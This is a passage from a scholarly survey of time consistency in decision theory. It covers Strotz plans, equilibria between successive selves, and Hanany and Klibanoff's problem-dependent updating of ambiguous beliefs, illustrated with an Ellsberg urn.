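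Zhang constructs a continuous-time problem in which no decision is the last one before the end. The decision maker sets a control between −1 and 1 at every moment, and the only Strotz plan is to keep it at 0, which gives a cost of 0. Another plan switches between 1 and −1 at shorter and shorter intervals as the end approaches. Its cost is −1/32 at the start and is negative at every later date before the end. Zhang argues that separate players in a game may fail to cooperate because they distrust each other, but that a person has no such reason to distrust her future selves.

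This is convincing if she can build trust in herself. If she cannot, she will not carry out the better plan, because there will always be moments when she prefers to depart from it. Zhang does not claim that the alternative is optimal, and leaves open how to choose a plan that is consistent over time and that no other plan improves on at every date.

There may also be too many Strotz plans, or none of the desired form. Economists model these plans as equilibria of a game between successive selves. In *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, Ekeland and Lazrak (2008) study successive governments that decide how much a country should save. They find a continuum of possible long-run capital levels, because each government's best choice depends on what it expects later ones to do. They select the highest level by requiring an equilibrium that successive governments would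 not want to agree to replace with another. They also report that Peleg and Yaari found a finite problem with no equilibrium in which decisions depend only on the current state, although Goldman later showed that equilibria exist if decisions can depend on the past.

### Fitting later preferences to the plan

The decision maker can adapt her later preferences to the plan instead of adapting the plan to those preferences. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) shows how to do this when she considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set.

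One example uses a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn. It contains 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A decision maker bets on whether a ball drawn from the urn is black or red, and a losing bet costs her 1. In one problem she also loses if the ball is yellow, and in the other she loses nothing if it is yellow. Before betting, she learns whether the ball is yellow. She considers any probability of red between 1/4 and 5/12 possible.

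| Bet | Yellow | Highest expected cost at the start | Highest expected cost once she knows it is not yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Costs 1 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| Red | Costs 1 | 0.750 | 0.571 |
| Black | Costs 0 | 0.417 | 0.556 |
| Red | Costs 0 | 0.333 | 0.571 |

She plans to bet on black in the first problem and on red in the second, each time choosing the bet whose chances she knows better. In the last column, she updates every probability in her set by the usual rule. She then prefers black in both problems, so she would abandon her plan in the second.

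Hanany and Klibanoff update only some of the probabilities. After the usual update, the chance of black ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. The bettor keeps values of at least 1/2 in the first problem and at most 1/2 in the second, so each planned bet stays optimal. A single value of 1/2 would work for both problems unless each also offers a hedge that costs 17/36 on both black and red. With the hedge, the original plans are still optimal at the start, but to keep them optimal later she needs a chance of black of at least 19/36 in the first problem and at most 17/36 in the second, so her updated beliefs must depend on the problem.

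This makes the chosen plan time consistent without making her preferences dynamically consistent in general. The test compares the plan only with feasible alternatives that have the same outcomes if the ball is yellow. Hanany and Klibanoff show that many stronger requirements are impossible for any updating rule to satisfy. Shapiro and Li's construction has a similar limitation.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, extend the approach to most models of people who dislike unknown probabilities. In one of these models, the decision maker considers two theories about an urn with 90 balls equally likely. When she learns that the ball drawn is not yellow, the usual update gives a weight of 0.417 to the theory in which red is rare. Their rule gives that theory 0.459 if she planned to bet on black and 0.376 if she planned to bet on red. They argue that someone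 choosing an updating rule in advance would want such a rule, because it leads to the best outcome by her original preferences.

The main objection is that her decision depends on events that can no longer happen. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, the two problems offer the same bets at the same cost, yet she bets on black in one and on red in the other. Backward induction rules this out because it treats the rest of the tree as a complete problem. She therefore can't use it, and must find her plan before she can work out her later preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff accept this, because any method that uses backward induction would force her to give up one of the two original choices. Someone who considers those choices reasonable has a reason to accept the dependence on yellow, but someone who agrees with Shapiro's criterion will see that dependence as a reason to reconsider the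 original preferences.
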